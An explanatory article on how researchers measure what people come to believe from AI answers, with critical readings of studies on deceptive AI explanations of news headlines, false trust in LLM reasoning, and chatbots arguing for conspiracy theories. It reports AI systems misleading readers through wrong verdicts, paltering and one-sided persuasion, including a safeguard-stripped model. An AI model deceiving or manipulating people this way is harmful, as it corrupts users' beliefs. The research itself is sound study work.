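# Testing what people believe after reading AI answers and explanations

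## What a belief test is and how it measures false beliefs

A belief test measures what people believe after seeing an AI system's output. Researchers give them a set of questions or statements, each called a probe. The output is usually text from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and researchers usually want to know whether the text misleads its readers. Psychologists developed most of the method in the 1970s by testing students who had watched films of car accidents. Researchers now apply it to AI-written explanations, summaries and advice, and to whole conversations.

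Most checks of AI output examine only the text. A person or a program splits an answer into single claims and compares each one with a reliable source. This works very well on some material, such as revenue figures, where errors can be found without testing readers. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of checking by formal logic, describes a system that compares financial claims with filed data. The system accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while rival methods accepted between 6 and 92.

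### What checking the text leaves out

People conclude more from a text than its sentences state. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers typically assume that the fight came first, and often that it helped cause the break-up. If John had decided a week before the fight, both halves of the sentence would still be true, and a checker that checks each half separately would pass them. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering.

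Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built 1,303 test cases on this principle. They split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had a language model rewrite the result as a smooth story. Every event in the new story happens in the source, but the order suggests the wrong causes. They measured how well automatic checkers could tell the accurate summaries from the shuffled ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A well-known checker that verifies each fact separately scored 50.45. The best score, 64.23, came from a model that read the whole text at once. The models tested are old and mostly small, and a current one would probably do better at reading the whole text. A better model would not fix the fact-by-fact method, though, because splitting a text into single facts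 removes their order.

Omission can do similar damage. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studied AI models that discuss news stories with one another and found that the facts left after a discussion could mislead when caveats or counterevidence had been dropped. However, a language model made that judgment, and no readers took part.

Much of this work also predicts what readers will believe without asking them. In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports, whether or not the individual statements are true. This is a good definition that takes the reader into account, but in Yi's dataset the reader's interpretation is an annotated label of what people would likely conclude. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao propose a similar method as a remedy, in which a language model lists the inferences people would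 draw from a claim and a logical checker tests each one. Both methods take little effort and may often be right, but researchers still have to ask readers what they believe to find out how accurate the predictions are.

A text may also contain a plain falsehood that no reader believes. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks, the standard task sets developers use to score models, cannot show whether manipulation succeeds. Manipulation succeeds only if a person's view changes, and benchmarks record only the model's output.

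### The parts of a basic experiment

The rest of this section uses an invented example. Road accidents in a city fell by a fifth in the year after a tram line opened. The city also lowered its speed limit that year, and the lower limit explains the whole fall. Someone asks an AI system about the tram. The system correctly states the opening date and the fall in accidents but doesn't mention the speed limit.

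This answer is the stimulus, meaning the one text, headline, answer or conversation topic that participants get. The experimenters recruit, say, 200 people and randomly assign some of them to read it. People who choose to read about trams may already differ from people who don't, but random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start. Any later difference between them comes from the text or from luck, and the experimenters can use statistics to estimate the role of luck.

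The control arm is the group that does not see the misleading output. Its members may read nothing, an honest answer that mentions the speed limit, or something on another subject. A comparison with people who read nothing measures the total effect of the AI answer, while a comparison with readers of the honest answer measures the effect of leaving out the speed limit. Studies differ a good deal in what their control participants read, which can be easy to miss when the group is described only as a "control". In the DeepMind study, control participants read fixed information cards that leaned towards one side, so the experiment measured what the AI conversation added to one-sided reading.

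The next step is the exposure, which can be static or a dialogue. In static exposure, everyone reads the same fixed text and cannot reply. In dialogue exposure, each person talks with the AI system live, which is closer to ordinary use, but the wording differs between participants. Many experiments then add a short, unrelated distraction task, such as a few minutes of a puzzle or simple game, so that people forget the exact wording and their answers depend on what they took away from the text.

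Participants then answer the probes. "The tram line made the roads safer" is a critical item because it states the falsehood that the AI output implied. Experimenters mix it with filler items about things the output did not distort. Fillers hide the purpose of the test and reveal which people agree with everything. If readers of the tram answer also agree more often that the city closed its centre to lorries, which is false and appears nowhere in the text, the problem is a general tendency to say yes. Participants may answer yes or no, pick a point on a scale, or give a credence, which is how probable they think the statement is, usually from 0 to 100.

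The experimenters then score the answers to get a number for each group, as the next part of this section explains. The last step is debriefing, in which they tell participants what was false and why they showed it. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written text and a compulsory quiz. Debriefing is this thorough because people can keep a belief even after the evidence for it is withdrawn, a tendency psychologists call belief perseverance.

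### Two ways to put a number on it

The simpler measure compares the groups once, after exposure. Suppose that 52 of the 100 people who read the tram answer agree that the tram made the roads safer, and 20 of the 100 people in the control arm agree. The effect of the answer is 52 − 20 = 32 percentage points. The control arm shows how many people would have believed the claim anyway. Without it, an experimenter would attribute all 52 agreements to the AI answer.

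The other measure asks everyone for a credence twice, before and after. A person's later rating minus the earlier one is the belief shift. Say the readers' average credence goes from 35 to 60 and the control arm's goes from 37 to 42. Then

(60 − 35) − (42 − 37) = 25 − 5 = 20 points.

The control arm's ratings shifted by five points because ratings drift even when nobody reads anything misleading. People reconsider, or the question itself suggests an idea to them. Subtracting the control arm's shift removes the drift that the groups share, and measuring each person's change from their own starting rating removes the small chance difference between the groups at the outset (35 versus 37).

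*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) shows how much the subtraction matters. It tested whether a label that identifies a chatbot as AI makes it less persuasive. Support for a policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 among people who talked to the labelled chatbot and by 12.6 points among people who talked to the chatbot without a label. Without the second figure, the 13.1-point rise could be mistaken for an effect of the label. The difference was only half a point, and the study could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Because the control group also talked to a persuasive chatbot, this difference measures the effect of the label, not how persuasive the chatbot was.

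Asking people to rate a claim before they see the AI answer can affect how they read it. A reader who has just rated "The tram line made the roads safer" knows what to look for in the text. Researchers use the term "reactivity" for changes caused by the test questions themselves. A control arm that answers the same early question accounts for changes in ratings that would happen without the AI answer, but it cannot correct for people reading the answer differently because of the question. Comparing the arms only after exposure avoids this problem but usually requires more participants for the same precision.

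### Loftus's experiments

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus faced most of these problems fifty years ago. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 150 students a short film of a car accident. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and asked the remaining 50 nothing about speed. A week later, they asked all the students, "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed into" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed.

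*Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) used a more blatant falsehood. Half of 150 students were asked how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", although there was no barn. A week later, 17.3% of that half reported having seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the other half.

Loftus acknowledged that any mention of a barn might have produced the same result. Her next experiment used three groups of 50 people. One group answered 40 filler questions about a film. Another answered the fillers plus five direct questions about things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" The third answered the fillers plus five questions that presupposed those things, such as whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus. A week later, the filler-only group said yes to the five false items 8.4% of the time, compared with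 15.6% for the direct-question group and 29.2% for the presupposition group.

The misleading questions added 20.8 percentage points over the control arm. Only asking about the items added 7.2 points, about a third of that increase. This effect is called reactivity, and it matters for anyone who plans to give people the same probe twice. The items also differed a lot. No one in the control arm remembered a truck at the beginning of the film, but 26% remembered a woman pushing a baby carriage, although a man had pushed it. Each critical item needs its own baseline because people can believe some falsehoods without being misled.

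It is harder to tell whether people who give the false answer believe it, because they may remember what they saw and go along with what the experimenter seems to want. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed students slides of a car at a stop sign or a yield sign, then gave them a questionnaire that mentioned either the right or the wrong sign. After a 20-minute filler task, the students chose between two slides. With the right sign in the questionnaire, 75% chose correctly. With the wrong one, 41% did, which is worse than guessing. In a follow-up, the experimenters explained the purpose of the study and asked people both which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. This gave anyone who had only been going along a chance to say so, and 12% of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong slide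 did.

Seventeen people is not many, and newer work suggests that people's wish to oblige plays some part. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated one of the 1978 experiments online and again found that misled people reported the correct sign less often. They then gave participants four possible answers instead of two and let them bet points on their confidence. The effect shrank but did not go away. Belief tests on AI output should therefore hide their purpose and, where possible, give people a reason to answer accurately.

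The three steps of event, misleading information and memory test became a standard procedure, and psychologists named the result the misinformation effect. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies with 59,079 participants and finds a large average effect of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Results vary so much between studies that the average poorly predicts the result of any new experiment. Loftus also co-authored *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), in which a chatbot asks the leading questions.

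Loftus's study still differs from most AI belief tests because her students had seen the film and so had their own evidence against the barn. Someone who asks a chatbot about a distant city's tram usually has no such evidence.

### Trust, judged correctness and belief

Experimenters can ask readers of the tram answer how far they trust the AI system, whether its answer is correct, and whether the tram line made the roads safer. The first question measures their attitude to the system and the second their judgement of the text. Only the third measures what they believe happened in the city. Each sentence in the answer is true, so readers who call it correct are right, but they may still hold a false belief about the tram line's effect on safety.

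*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured both how much people trusted an AI tool and whether they judged its answers correct. The 162 participants checked answers that the tool had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. Some participants had the full article to check against, some had three relevant paragraphs, and some had an explanation written by a language model. People with the full article accepted 71.5% of the answers, close to the ideal 70%. People with the AI explanations accepted 86.5% and missed more of the errors. They also trusted the tool more, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article.

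Trust and acceptance had a correlation of 0.57 across all participants, a solid link that still leaves about two thirds of the variation in acceptance unexplained. It also matters what the trust question is about. People rated the AI explanations as trustworthy as others rated the full article, both at 5.7, so a survey about the explanations alone would have found nothing wrong. Neither trust nor acceptance measures what people believe about the animals. For example, one false answer moved a Scottish study to Alberta, and in a belief test researchers would ask people afterwards where the study took place.

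People's ratings of how accurate a text is can also change without their other opinions changing. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made readers rate content as less accurate but had no significant effect on their support for the policy it described. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans, labels changed neither the accuracy ratings nor how much the messages shifted attitudes, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. Support for a policy is an attitude and cannot be false in the way that a belief about accidents can, so these two studies are only indirectly relevant to belief tests. The chatbot interviews are more relevant because they tested memories of a real event. In those interviews, people's ratings of how trustworthy the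 AI was did not significantly predict how many false memories they formed.

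## Deceptive and honest explanations of news headlines

One simple belief test asks people to rate the same claim before and after they read an AI explanation of it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with news headlines in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. An AI system told American readers whether each headline was true or false, and it was wrong about half the time. Readers' beliefs shifted towards the wrong verdicts, and shifted further when the AI also gave an explanation. The researchers also concluded that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones do, which is a more surprising claim with weaker evidence behind it.

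### How the experiment worked

The headline analysis covers 589 people, who each read 20 headlines and rated them on a slider anywhere from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After rating each headline, participants saw AI feedback and could revise their rating on a second slider. The researchers randomly assigned about half the people to see only a verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", and the other half to see a verdict with an explanation. Everyone got both correct and wrong verdicts. In this study, "honest" means the verdict was correct, and "deceptive" means it was wrong.

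GPT-3, a language model first released in 2020, wrote the explanations. The researchers showed it 12 sample explanations from professional fact-checks, then a headline, and had it complete either "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". They generated five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. A program ranked these by how close their meaning was to the headline's and how little they repeated themselves, and the researchers checked the highest-ranked ones by hand for truth and logic. After further exclusions, 28 headlines remained, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two kinds did not differ significantly in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity.

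The honest and deceptive explanations could still differ in other ways. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists all the texts. One true headline reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. The honest explanation was only that Biden had been in Poland in March. The deceptive one was that he had never visited troops there, and had instead visited troops in Germany who might be sent to Poland. The deceptive explanation is more specific, which may make it more convincing, and a word count would not detect that. Some honest explanations also contain mistakes, such as one that calls Jens Stoltenberg, then the head of NATO, its deputy secretary-general.

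The counts of people and ratings vary between versions of the paper. The 2024 abstract by Danry and colleagues gives 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings, but the groups in that version add up to 1,199 people and 23,980 ratings, and another passage mentions 1,209 recruits. The 1,199 people include 610 who rated trivia statements and 589 who read headlines. Of the headline readers, 289 saw only verdicts and 300 also saw explanations. The 2025 abstract covers only the headline readers and gives 11,780 ratings (589 × 20), but the methods section still has the old total of 23,840. These discrepancies look like editing errors, and a difference of seven people would hardly affect the results.

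### What an explanation adds to a wrong verdict

The average ratings after feedback follow from the coefficients in the main regression table of Danry and colleagues:

| Headlines | Correct verdict only | Correct verdict and explanation | Wrong verdict only | Wrong verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |

The verdict alone accounted for most of the effect. People who read "This is true" rated false headlines 0.71 points higher than people who read "This is false". For true headlines, ratings were 1.01 points lower after a wrong verdict than after a correct one. Adding a deceptive explanation to a wrong verdict moved ratings another 0.25 points in the wrong direction for both true and false headlines. Adding an honest explanation to a correct verdict moved ratings less, by 0.15 points for true headlines and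 0.07 for false ones.

The published text gives much larger effects on true headlines, a fall of 1.72 points from the wrong verdict and a further 0.72 from the explanation. Those numbers are interaction terms, which measure how much an effect on true headlines differs from the same effect on false ones. The effect of a wrong verdict on true headlines is therefore its effect on false headlines plus the interaction term, or 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01.

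This is the most solid result in the study, even with the smaller numbers. The two randomly assigned groups read headlines from the same set and got the same kinds of verdict, so a wrong verdict on any headline pushed both groups in the same direction. Only the explanation differed, and its effect was statistically significant.

The effect of explanations did not carry over to trivia. In the 2024 version, 610 people rated statements such as "K is worth four points in Scrabble" (it is worth five). Wrong verdicts changed their ratings of false statements a lot, by 1.19 points, but explanations had no significant additional effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less persuading. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines. Explanations may matter mainly when a reader has some reason to doubt the verdict.

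### Logic, reflection and trust

The researchers also sorted the explanations by whether they were logically valid. They called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict, and invalid if it could be true and the verdict still wrong. For the false headline that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize, the deceptive explanation was that Fauci had received honours for research on HIV, which, even if true, would not make the headline true. On false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations raised belief 0.35 points less than valid ones. On true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

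Danry and colleagues take this as a reason to teach people logic, which is sensible, but this result gives the idea little support. Only 11 of the 28 headlines were false, and the researchers labeled 4 of those headlines' deceptive explanations valid and 7 invalid, so a couple of unusual texts could produce the difference. They say the analysis covers only people who saw explanations, but the table gives 11,780 ratings, the total for everyone. If that number is right, about half the ratings came from people who never saw those explanations. The researchers also write that invalid explanations did not affect belief in false headlines, but in their table, readers rated false headlines 0.57 points higher after an invalid deceptive explanation than after an invalid honest one.

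Participants took a cognitive reflection test, which measures how carefully people think by using puzzles with intuitive but wrong answers. People with higher scores did not resist deceptive feedback significantly more than others, with or without an explanation. The test had only three puzzles per person, though, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, slightly more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines.

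People who trusted the AI system more were swayed more by its wrong verdicts. For each extra standard deviation of trust, a wrong verdict raised ratings of false headlines by about 0.35 points more. Trust did not significantly change the explanation's additional effect. But the researchers asked about trust after the 20 headlines, so people may have reported more trust because they had just accepted most of the system's verdicts.

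### Room to move on the scale

The claim that deceptive explanations beat honest ones is based on a different measure. Danry and colleagues calculated how far each headline's rating moved, in either direction, between the first and second rating. Deceptive explanations moved ratings 0.40 points further than honest ones on true headlines and 0.29 points further on false ones. Both differences were significant, but the researchers had not preregistered the comparison, meaning they had not committed to it in writing before collecting the data.

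The trouble with this measure is that most readers lean towards the truth before they get any feedback. An honest explanation pushes them towards the end of the scale they are already near, and a deceptive one pushes them towards the far end. Suppose that a true headline starts at 3.8 and that readers always move 30% of the distance to the end that the explanation favours:

Honest: 0.30 × (5 − 3.8) = 0.36 points

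Deceptive: 0.30 × (3.8 − 1) = 0.84 points

The deceptive explanation looks more than twice as persuasive, although readers responded to both in the same way.

The 30% rule is made up, but a perfectly rational reader would show a similar imbalance. A rating of 3.8 is 70% of the way up the scale, so it can be treated as a 70% credence that the headline is true, or odds of 7 to 3. Evidence that triples the odds raises them to 21 to 3, a credence of 87.5%, which is a rise of 17.5 points. Equally strong evidence against the headline lowers them to 7 to 9, a credence of about 44%, which is a fall of about 26 points.

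The published analysis does not correct for this. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues provide the data needed to do so, participants' raw ratings, in their public online archive, *deceptive-ai*. The best check would use only ratings that started near 3, the midpoint of the scale. The tables in the paper are enough for a rougher check.

The table of rating changes has the wrong column labels. The "News Headlines" column, with 2,336 ratings, must cover false headlines, and the "Trivia Items" column, with 3,664, must cover true ones. Together they contain 6,000 ratings, exactly the number of headline ratings from the 300 people who saw explanations. The second column holds 61% of those ratings, which matches the share of headlines that were true (17 of 28). With the labels corrected, honest explanations moved ratings by 0.54 points on true headlines and 0.39 on false ones, while deceptive explanations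 moved them by 0.94 on true headlines and 0.68 on false ones.

The starting ratings can be estimated from the final ratings and the average movement. True headlines ended at 3.77 after honest explanations, having moved by 0.54 on average, so their starting average was at least 3.23. After deceptive explanations they ended at 2.36, having moved by 0.94 on average, so their starting average was at most 3.30. Explanations were randomly assigned, so the two starting averages should be nearly equal, between 3.23 and 3.30. By the same reasoning, false headlines started between 1.96 and 2.00. These narrow ranges also suggest that almost all the movement was towards the AI verdict.

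| Headline and explanation | Start | End | Change | Distance available | Share covered | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, honest | 3.23 | 3.77 | 0.54 | 1.77 | 31% | 1.8 times |
| True, deceptive | 3.30 | 2.36 | 0.94 | 2.30 | 41% | 2.6 times |
| False, honest | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 39% | 1.9 times |
| False, deceptive | 1.96 | 2.64 | 0.68 | 3.04 | 22% | 2.2 times |

On true headlines, deceptive explanations still have a larger effect than honest ones under both corrections, but the difference is smaller. If readers had covered the same share of the available distance in both directions, deceptive explanations would have moved them about 0.70 points, compared with 0.54 for honest ones. The difference in room to move would then account for 0.16 of the 0.40-point gap. The invented example exaggerates the problem because real readers started closer to the middle than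 3.8.

For false headlines, whether honest or deceptive explanations were more persuasive depends on the correction. Honest explanations were much more effective when measured by share of the distance (39% compared with 22%), but deceptive explanations were still slightly more effective when measured by odds. Neither scale is clearly the right one, so the claim that deception is more persuasive is unproven for these headlines.

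These figures come from group averages, and the individual ratings could give different ones. Danry and colleagues report that accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after deceptive explanations than before any feedback, but the averages above imply a fall of about 21 points if accuracy runs from 0 to 100 along the rating scale. They may have scored accuracy differently.

### The earlier result of "just as convincing"

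The same group had reached a different conclusion in an earlier, smaller experiment. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just As Convincing As Honest*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) had 128 people judge 14 headlines before and after reading an explanation. They converted the ratings to an accuracy score on which 100% means complete confidence in the right answer. Before the explanations, people scored 53.1% on true headlines and 62.7% on false ones. Honest explanations raised the scores to 83.9% and 79.3%, and deceptive ones lowered them to 41.7% and 25.8%.

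Averaged over true and false headlines, that is a gain of 23.7 points from honest explanations and a loss of 24.2 points from deceptive ones. The title describes those averages fairly, but the effects differed greatly between the two kinds of headline. On true headlines, honest explanations moved people by 30.8 points and deceptive ones by only 11.4. On false headlines, honest explanations moved them by 16.6 points and deceptive ones by 36.9.

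Differences in how far beliefs could move cannot explain this pattern, because people started near the middle on true headlines. Explanations for "true" worked well whether or not they were honest. They moved beliefs 66% of the available distance on true headlines and 59% on false ones, while explanations for "false" moved them 21% on true headlines and 45% on false ones. In the later experiment, however, explanations for "false" covered the larger shares, so neither a general readiness to believe nor a general readiness to doubt fits both experiments. One experiment used 14 headlines and the other 28, so the choice of headlines may explain the difference. A later section discusses this problem.

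The 2022 experiment also varied whether people read that the explanations came from a human fact-checker or an AI system. Accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 56.1% and 57.6% respectively, and so was trust.

The two experiments show that deceptive explanations can change people's beliefs about as much as honest ones. They do not show that deception is generally more persuasive, and a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, described in the next section, found nearly equal shifts in both directions. Researchers comparing honest and deceptive texts can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing claims that people rate near the midpoint beforehand.

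### A slider that starts at the old answer

In the 2025 experiment, the second slider started at the participant's first rating, and the question above it was whether the participant would like to revise the estimate. This helps because people can't remember exactly where they put a slider. On a blank one, they would miss their old position slightly even if their opinion had not changed. Danry and colleagues measured the distance between the two ratings regardless of direction, so these misses would all have counted as persuasion.

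The disadvantage is that participants who do nothing still record an answer. An unchanged rating may come from someone who weighed the explanation and rejected it, or from someone who just wanted to move on to the next headline. If many people just moved on, the experiment underestimates how far explanations shift beliefs.

A pre-filled slider could also distort the comparison between honest and deceptive explanations. A reader who thinks a headline is probably true and learns that the AI system agrees has little reason to touch the slider, even if the reader now feels more certain. A reader who learns that the AI system disagrees has to decide whether to change the answer. Suppose that both kinds of explanation would shift every reader by 0.5 points on a blank slider. If 40 out of 100 readers leave the pre-filled slider alone after an honest explanation, and everyone moves it after a deceptive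 one, the average recorded shifts are 0.3 and 0.5. This effect would add to the one from room to move, and the archived ratings cannot be used to tell readers who left the slider alone despite a change in belief from readers whose belief did not change.

The experiment had no control group that rated headlines twice without feedback, so it couldn't measure how much ratings drift on their own. The drift is probably small, because the slider starts at the participant's old answer. A better test of the slider itself would give a random half of the participants a blank one and record the direction of each change, so that random errors in placing the slider cancel out. If the gap between honest and deceptive explanations were smaller with the blank slider, the starting position would be part of the reason for the gap.

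### False trust in answers that people cannot check

Newer AI systems often show users some of the reasoning behind an answer, and readers may take that reasoning as a sign that the answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Each participant judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of their basic pay.

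The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's full reasoning, the long text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of that reasoning. The fourth group read an argument for the answer that a different model wrote afterwards, and the fifth read arguments both for and against it.

The main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

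False trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

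Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust. By their own formula, however, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but knowledge was limited in all five groups.

Some of the confusion comes from the formula for false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. People who read a one-sided argument for the answer accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for people who saw no explanation. False trust still fell, because they also accepted many more right answers. For someone worried about AI systems misleading people, the share of wrong answers accepted is the more relevant measure. On that measure, only the one-sided argument did worse than no explanation, and only by 3.8 points.

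Even that difference could easily be due to chance. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so two groups would have to differ by roughly 14 points for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and by more because each person made four of those judgements. No gap in that column is that large. The low figure for arguments on both sides is promising and worth testing in a bigger experiment.

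False trust also depends on how often the AI system is wrong, which the researchers fixed at 50%. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, false trust with no explanation would have been about 9% instead of 47.3%. False trust scores from studies with different error rates are therefore not comparable.

Asking whether an answer is correct also measures less than the ratings in the headline experiment. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's only if they said they knew it immediately, so for everyone else the judgements don't show whether an explanation changed their mind. Yes-or-no judgements don't distinguish someone who is barely persuaded from someone who is certain, although the researchers asked about confidence separately.

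The judgement also doesn't measure what else people learned from the explanation. Suppose an AI system gets a physics problem wrong because its reasoning includes the false step that heavier objects fall faster in a vacuum. A participant may reject the final answer, earn the 25 cents, and still believe the false step afterwards. Researchers would have to use that step as a critical item and ask about it separately to find out.

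## True statements that mislead: conversations about conspiracy theories

The AI system in the headline experiment misled people with a false verdict, but a system can also mislead people while telling them almost nothing false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this directly. Across four studies, 3,996 American adults each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. In one study they also told it to use only accurate claims, and it still made people believe the theories more.

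### How the conversations worked

Participants wrote a sentence or two about a conspiracy theory they found uncertain, such as the idea that 9/11 was an inside job. A language model checked that the description expressed doubt, and people who had described firm belief or rejection could try once more. An AI tool then restated the description as a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 ("Definitely false") to 100 ("Definitely true"). The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. These people exchanged up to ten messages with the model and then rated the same statement again.

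Using undecided people makes the two directions easier to compare. Conspiracy believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so testing whether AI can talk believers out of theories and sceptics into them would mean comparing different kinds of people. The average starting point in Study 1 was also about 55, which left nearly as much room to move up as down. The headline experiment did not have this advantage.

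Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, and the corresponding changes were a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9 points. The rise and the fall did not differ significantly in size in either study, and the standard safeguards made no clear difference.

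The averages are similar, but the individual shifts differ. In Study 1, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. Small shifts were more common among people who heard arguments in favour. Costello and colleagues think that the model persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and fewer people to abandon one more completely. The scale may explain part of the difference, though, because nobody who began above 60 could rise by 40 points and nobody who began below 40 could fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so the upper limit probably affected more people.

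People also liked the model better when it argued for the theory, probably because it was agreeing with something they already half suspected. They rated its arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 points among people who heard the case against the theory. The researchers asked about trust both before and after the conversation, so they could measure actual changes in trust, which the headline experiment could not.

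### What a control arm would have added

Every participant talked with a model that argued about their own theory, and there was no control group that rated a theory before and after an unrelated conversation. The measured shifts therefore include any drift that would have happened anyway. If ratings would have risen by 2 points without any argument, the real effects in Study 1 would be 11.6 points up and 14.1 points down, and arguing against the theory would look more powerful than arguing for it. If ratings would have fallen by 2 points, the real effects would be 15.6 points up and 10.1 points down.

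The gap between the two groups, 13.6 + 12.1 = 25.7 points, is the same in both cases because drift moves both groups equally. The experiment is therefore very good evidence that the side the model takes affects what people believe, but weaker evidence that the model is equally persuasive in both directions.

Some drift is likely because of how the researchers selected people. Ratings are a bit random, so someone who usually answers 80 may answer 74 once, get into the study, and later go back to 80. Someone who usually answers 20 can likewise get in by answering higher than usual, then drop back. These shifts offset each other, but not necessarily exactly.

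Studies of this kind can include control groups. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments, with 472 and 1,042 Americans, in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in 2025. All participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Some talked with a model that tried to change their minds, while control participants either discussed something irrelevant with a model or read a fact sheet. Belief was significantly lower after the persuasive conversations in both experiments, so drift over time cannot explain the whole effect of arguing against a theory. Neither experiment tested arguments for a conspiracy theory, so the rise in belief that Costello and colleagues found still needs to be compared with a control group.

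### Refusals and weaker arguments

In Study 3, the researchers gave the standard GPT-4o the same task but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A second AI system rated the accuracy of the model's claims from 0 to 100.

| Study | Model | Shift when arguing for | Shift when arguing against | Accuracy of claims for | Accuracy of claims against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
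| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.55 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

The instruction barely changed how well the model argued against conspiracy theories, but it cut the effect of arguing for them by more than half. (An earlier version of the paper gives 4.83 points instead of 4.55.)

The figure of 4.55 points combines two effects. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for the theory, it did not do so. Belief fell by about 14 points in those conversations, which pulled the average down a lot. The average rise in the remaining conversations, x, can be worked out from the other numbers:

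0.854x − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.55, so x ≈ 7.8 points.

The drop from Study 2 to Study 3 was about 7.4 points. Refusals account for roughly 3.3 points (7.8 − 4.55) and less persuasive arguments for the other 4.1 (11.9 − 7.8). When the model did not refuse, it was still about two thirds as persuasive as it was without the instruction to be accurate, which is less reassuring than the overall average suggests.

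The earlier version of the paper reports bigger reductions among the compliant conversations, of 67% compared with Study 2 and 58% compared with Study 1. But the averages in the same version imply reductions of about 32% and 41%. The reported percentages are closer to the reductions across all conversations, including refusals.

The model may also have refused to argue for the least plausible theories, so that the compliant conversations were about theories with more true evidence to work with. To address this, Costello and colleagues had the model write the first reply it would have given under the opposite instruction, and kept only the theories it would argue both for and against. For these theories, arguing in favour was 3.2 points less effective than arguing against (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1). Accuracy probably does give the truth an advantage, but it could be a tiny one.

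An AI evaluator judged whether the model had complied based only on the model's first reply. The researchers also read 60 conversations in which the model had not complied, and found that it often began by supporting the theory but turned against it as it brought in accurate facts. Some conversations like this could have been counted as compliant because of their first reply. If any were, 7.8 points underestimates what the model can do when it supports the theory throughout.

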